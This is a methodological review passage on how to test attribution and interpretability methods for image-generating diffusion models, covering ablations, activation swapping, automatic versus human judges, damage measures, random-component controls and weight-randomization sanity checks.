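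Mazur and colleagues used prompts that placed a red object on the left, then tried to move it to the right by amplifying a text feature for "right" and reversing one for "left". At a strength of 3, the layout stayed the same in 98.8% of pictures. At 10, the red object appeared in the right half in 85%. At 30, annotators found 59 of 80 pictures degraded beyond recognition, and at 100 they found 74. A researcher who tried only a strength of 100 and checked whether the red object had left its place could have mistaken these degraded pictures for a success.

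The result of an ablation also depends on the replacement value (zero, an average or a value from another run). *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on language models in which this choice could reverse the ranking of attribution methods. Repeating an ablation with a second kind of replacement takes little extra work and helps guard against this problem.

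Changing one neuron at an early denoising step can alter the whole composition, even if the picture stays intact. Suppose a neuron draws clouds in a picture of a brown dog, and removing it shifts the dog to the left. If the researcher measures brown fur only inside the dog's old outline, the cloud neuron will seem to contribute to the dog. A detector that searches the whole picture avoids this mistake. Changing the neuron only at late steps would also avoid it, because the dog would stay in place, but it wouldn't test what the neuron does early on.

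Pictures from an ablated model also need to be compared with pictures the unedited model makes from the same noise. When Mazur and colleagues asked FLUX for five objects, it drew 5.31 on average without any intervention. If an edited model also averages 5.3, the edit has not changed the average count, even though the model misses the requested number.

### Swapping components between two generations

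Swapping in activations from another picture's generation avoids some unrealistic states, because the model actually produced each new activation. If swapping the activations of a few components turns a red door blue, those components carry enough of the difference between the two pictures to change the colour. Like attribution patching, the test misses components whose activations are the same in both runs. Swapping can still break a picture, because the mix of old and new activations may be one that doesn't occur in normal generation.

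Yamamoto and colleagues guarded against this by separately asking the judging model whether the swapped picture was broken, with the two original pictures as references. They counted a picture as a failure only if it no longer showed a recognisable object or scene. A picture with a checker pattern or smears over a recognisable door was classed as "degraded" and could still count as a success.

They also tested only pairs of prompts for which two models could detect the intended difference in the unedited pictures. This makes the outcome easier to judge, but the success rates therefore apply to clear-cut cases. For example, they would probably have excluded a pair in which both doors were purplish.

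### The judge

After the neurons are changed, a classifier, a vision-language model or a person has to judge whether the image changed as expected, for example whether a door is now blue. The test becomes circular if the judge is too similar to the method used to compute the target score. In *GAN Dissection*, for instance, the same kind of segmentation network guided the search for tree channels and measured how many tree pixels disappeared when those channels were removed. If that network mistakes a green texture for a tree, the search will tend to select channels that draw the texture, and removing them will look like removing trees.

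A less obvious overlap is that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the questions and answers on which Yamamoto and colleagues trained their reader, and also judged their swapped pictures. If Luna tends to call orange doors red, the reader may have learned to do the same, and Luna would then confirm the reader's mistake.

Mazur and colleagues relied mainly on human annotators, who labelled 4,099 pairs of unedited and edited pictures without knowing which intervention had produced each edit. Five of the ten experiments had three annotators, whose agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is complete agreement) was between 0.71 and 0.80. The other five had only one annotator, so it is unknown how much another person would have disagreed.

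A vision-language model then labelled the same pictures. It agreed with the annotator 99.7% of the time on whether a cat was present in a room. It agreed with individual annotators only 49% of the time on whether a stick was still a baseball bat, while the annotators agreed with one another 79% of the time. The model was also less likely to label pictures as degraded. In the experiment with "left" and "right", it labelled 71.3% of pictures as degraded at the highest strength, compared with 92.5% for annotators. An automatic judge may therefore be reliable for one question and poor for another, so researchers should check it against people on the question they are asking.

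### Damage to the rest of the picture

A success rate is hard to interpret without a measure of what else changed. For example, Mazur and colleagues amplified red features in pictures of a red object and a blue one to see whether the blue object would turn red. It did in 25% of the pictures, but in 62.5% the surroundings turned red instead. Amplifying these features can evidently add red, but it gives only limited control over where the red appears.

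Tests of removal also need to measure how well the network still draws other objects. Nguyen and colleagues compared CAD with the method from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, which retrains the network. Retraining removed the target object more thoroughly: a classifier recognised it in an average of 0.7% of pictures, compared with 1.8% after CAD's edit. But retraining also did more damage to the other nine objects, which the classifier recognised in 51% of pictures, compared with 71% after CAD's edit.

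One way to combine the two measures is to compare methods at an equal amount of overall change. In their steering experiments, Yamamoto and colleagues measured this change with DreamSim, a network's estimate of how different two pictures look to people. For each limit on the average change, they chose the strength that gave each method its best success rate. The comparison here is with Concept Sliders, which trains small additions to the weights from pairs of prompts:

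| Limit on average change | Steering with the language-model reader | Concept Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 41% | 17% |
| 0.4 | 68% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 76% |

The reader's advantage is large under the tightest limit and small under the loosest, so a study that reported only one row could give quite different impressions depending on the row. This kind of limit also suits rain, which should leave the street where it was, better than watercolour, which is supposed to change how the whole image looks.

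Researchers also commonly measure damage by averaging scores over unrelated prompts. When Nguyen and colleagues removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, they generated pictures for 30,000 ordinary captions, and the match between pictures and captions hardly changed (CLIPScore fell from 31.32 to 31.30). But an average this broad can hide the loss of a few related concepts, so a researcher who removes English springers should also test other breeds of dog.

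### Random components and rival rules

Changing randomly chosen components tests whether an attribution method's selection matters. If changing any 32 components turned a red door blue, the 32 that the method picked would be no better than others. Random components are easy to beat, though, because most components in a large network barely affect any given attribute. The random components should at least match the chosen ones in type and size.

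Yamamoto and colleagues drew their type-matched random components from outside the 64 highest-scoring ones. This leaves plenty of attention heads but perhaps few influential MLPs, because the blocks they scored contain only 21 image-stream MLPs. The control may therefore be slightly weaker than a completely random draw.

A more demanding control selects the same number of components with a simpler rule. Shi and colleagues and Mazur and colleagues both make this comparison, using rules based on activation. If activation alone finds equally good components, the backward pass has not improved the selection.

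Mazur and colleagues multiplied every chosen feature by −80, which moves a feature with an activation of 5 ten times as far as one with an activation of 0.5. A rule that favours very active features therefore intervenes more strongly, even though each rule chooses four features. The researchers didn't tune the strength for each rule, so the contrast rule that destroyed most of the objects might have done better at a lower strength.

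Nguyen and colleagues' comparison with ConceptPrune, which uses activations to choose weights, is less balanced. They followed ConceptPrune's recommended settings and let it remove up to 2% of the weights in the layers it edits, but limited CAD to 0.1%. ConceptPrune left the removed object recognisable in 13% of pictures and the other objects in 66%. CAD did better on both measures, but it's unclear how much of ConceptPrune's extra damage comes from choosing worse weights and how much from removing more of them.

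### Totals, seeds and prompts

Checking that the contributions add up to the target score helps find programming errors and lost relevance, but a useless rule that divided the score equally among all neurons would also pass. The check is more informative after a method has discarded something. When Mazur and colleagues pruned their graphs, for example, the average error in the total grew by about four percentage points, which shows roughly how much the smaller graphs leave out.

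Researchers can also repeat the attribution with different noise or a reworded prompt. If the same neurons rank highest each time, the result is not an accident of one image. Agreement can still be misleading, because a method that always favoured the same very active neurons would give consistent results whatever the target.

Disagreement between graphs may reflect a real difference between pictures. On the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", Mazur and colleagues found weak contributions from red text features to a blue image feature, but only for three of five starting noises. Amplifying the red features turned the cup red in those three pictures. In the other two, it coloured the background and left the cup blue, a difference that averaging the five graphs would have hidden.

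An attribution is even more convincing if components chosen on some pictures also work on others. Mazur and colleagues took their baseball-bat features from the graph for one prompt and tested them on 16 prompts. But they found their examples by inspecting about 2,000 features and building about 150 graphs, then keeping those that suggested a testable explanation. The success rates therefore describe promising cases rather than a typical graph, though the researchers didn't select for interventions that later succeeded, which would have been much worse.

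### Deletion, insertion and retraining

Several tests come from research on classifiers, where the attribution usually scores pixels. In a deletion test, the researcher removes pixels from the most to the least important and plots how quickly the classifier's confidence falls. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the pixels back in the same order. A steep curve shows that the ranking puts influential pixels first, although the grey holes left by deletion may lower the classifier's confidence for other reasons.

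For a generator, the researcher would remove neurons instead of pixels and generate a new picture from the same noise at each point on the curve. A second curve would have to track general damage, because the tree will always disappear once enough neurons are gone. Nguyen and colleagues did something similar by varying the share of weights that CAD zeroes. Recognition of the other objects eventually fell too, but only after recognition of the removed object had almost reached zero. If both had fallen together, CAD would just have been breaking the model.

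Insertion needs a different starting point, because a generator with all its neurons switched off doesn't produce a blank version of the picture. Yamamoto and colleagues swap 4, 8, 16 and 32 components, which works as an insertion curve that starts from another generated picture. Swapping everything at every step would reproduce the second picture, so the beginning of the curve distinguishes a good ranking from a bad one.

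ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The researcher removes the top-ranked pixels from all the training images, trains a new classifier on them, and measures how much accuracy drops. The new classifier was trained on images with missing pixels, so a drop in accuracy indicates that the removed pixels carried information. If accuracy hardly drops, the remaining pixels may contain the same information.

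The counterpart for a generator would be to remove the top-ranked neurons and train the network again without them. This would take a lot of compute, and it would also change the question, because the new network can learn to draw trees with other neurons. The removed neurons would then be replaceable, but they could still have contributed to the original network's trees. Briefly training the ablated network on pictures without trees might be more useful, since it would let the network adapt to the gap without teaching it trees again. If the trees came back, the ablation had probably just disrupted the network. A copy with random neurons removed would also need the same training, in case the training itself made the network forget trees.

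### Randomizing the weights

An attribution meant to explain a network should change when the network does. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a classifier's trained weights with random ones and comparing the heat maps before and after. They randomized either one layer at a time or successive layers until the whole network was random. They also trained classifiers on images with shuffled labels, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, gave much the same maps despite these changes.

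In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found that the problem is widespread among methods that replace the gradient with their own rules for the backward pass. In tests on two large image classifiers, nearly all of these methods produced maps that depended little on the later layers, even though those layers determine the category. For a picture with a cat and a dog, one version of layer-wise relevance propagation gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

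The cause is easiest to see in rules that pass back only positive contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_k (a_k w_{kj})^+}\,R_j,$$

where the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. Each layer then mixes the relevance of the layer after it, and never subtracts. Suppose that every layer has two neurons, and each passes 60% of its relevance to its counterpart in the previous layer and 40% to the other neuron. The explanation for "cat" starts as (1, 0) and the one for "dog" as (0, 1). One layer back they are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and after five layers they are (0.5002, 0.4998) and (0.4998, 0.5002). Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of the form $c\gamma^\top$. Multiplied by any starting vector $v$, it gives

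$$c\,(\gamma^\top v),$$

so the choice of category affects only the overall size of the result and not its pattern.

Negative contributions can prevent this. If each neuron passed 150% to its counterpart and −50% to the other, the difference between "cat" and "dog" would double at every layer. The plain gradient and the basic relevance rule keep negative terms and don't have the problem. DeepLIFT, the one modified method that passed, lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and it failed when Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction.

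*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers another reading, in which the maps from modified rules represent the input information that a network uses. The maps might then still be informative, but they wouldn't score each input's contribution. This matters for diffusion models because the variant of relevance propagation that did better in Achtibat and colleagues' removal test also favours positive contributions. Before using such a rule across dozens of blocks, a researcher should check that "red" and "blue" give different neuron scores.

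Passing the randomization test proves little, since a method that returned random numbers would also pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that attributions from unmodified gradients change when the weights are randomized, but suggests that this may be partly because random weights make gradients noisier. Results also depend on the images. Guided backpropagation passed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label.

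*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both randomization tests to networks that both locate and name objects. The tests need further changes for a generator, because random weights turn its picture into noise and leave nothing to explain. A researcher can leave the generator unchanged and randomize the last layer of the classifier that supplies the target score. The picture stays the same, but the "tree" score loses its meaning, so the neuron scores should change. To test the generator's layers, the researcher can fix the latent at one denoising step and randomize a single block.

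Attribution produces a list of neuron scores, so the comparison before and after randomization should use ranks, not the visual similarity of heat maps. The ranks may still stay similar when a later block is randomized, because this doesn't change the activations of earlier neurons at that step, and very active neurons tend to keep high scores under gradient times activation. NAM would be even less affected, since it can rank a neuron by its activation alone. Comparing the gradients separately avoids this influence of the activations.

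### Edits as evidence

Several studies support an attribution by editing the components it selects, but a result from language models weakens this argument. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used causal tracing to find the layers where a model seemed to store a fact, then tried to change the fact at different layers. The location found by tracing didn't predict which layers were best to edit. Nguyen and colleagues take this to imply that causal analysis and editing may answer different questions.

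An edit to an image generator can change a property of the picture even if the edited component doesn't determine that property. For example, a researcher could probably turn every red door blue by retraining the last layer of the decoder. That layer doesn't determine what colour the door should be, but everything passes through it on the way to the picture. An edit to a component that does contribute to the colour can also fail if other components compensate for the change.

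How much an edit shows depends on how freely the researcher can change the component. Zeroing a weight, as CAD does, or swapping in an activation from another run mostly tests what the component already does, while training new values for it tests what it could be made to do. Yamamoto and colleagues trained small additions to eight components, so their success shows that these components can control an attribute, but not that the model normally uses them for it.

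Editing high-scoring components gives useful evidence for an attribution if the same edit fails on low-scoring ones. A researcher can change the low-scoring components by the same amount, or give them the same amount of training, and compare both the intended effect and the damage. If editing the low-scoring components works just as well, the edit may be a good tool, but it doesn't support the attribution.

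The main studies of generators combine these tests in different ways:

| Study | Test | Control or comparison | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | Switching channels off and on | Random channels, for visible defects | Segmentation network for objects, Fréchet Inception Distance for defects |
| *StyleSpace Analysis* | Changing single channels | Overlap with other regions of the picture | The researchers' own inspection |
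| Nguyen and colleagues | Predicted against measured change; zeroing weights | Other objects and styles; rival editing methods | Image classifier, nudity detector, measures of image difference and quality |
| Shi and colleagues | Scaling features | Most active features; raw neurons | Share of each class, image quality, similarity to the unedited picture |
| Yamamoto and colleagues | Swapping components; training selected components | Random components of the same type; components for another attribute | Language model that accepts images |
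| Mazur and colleagues | Predicted against measured change; suppressing and amplifying features | Low-ranked features; three other selection rules | Blinded annotators and a vision-language model |
| Fang and colleagues | Reading words from output weights; size of the edit needed | Other scoring rules | CLIPScore for the words, size of the weight change for the edits |
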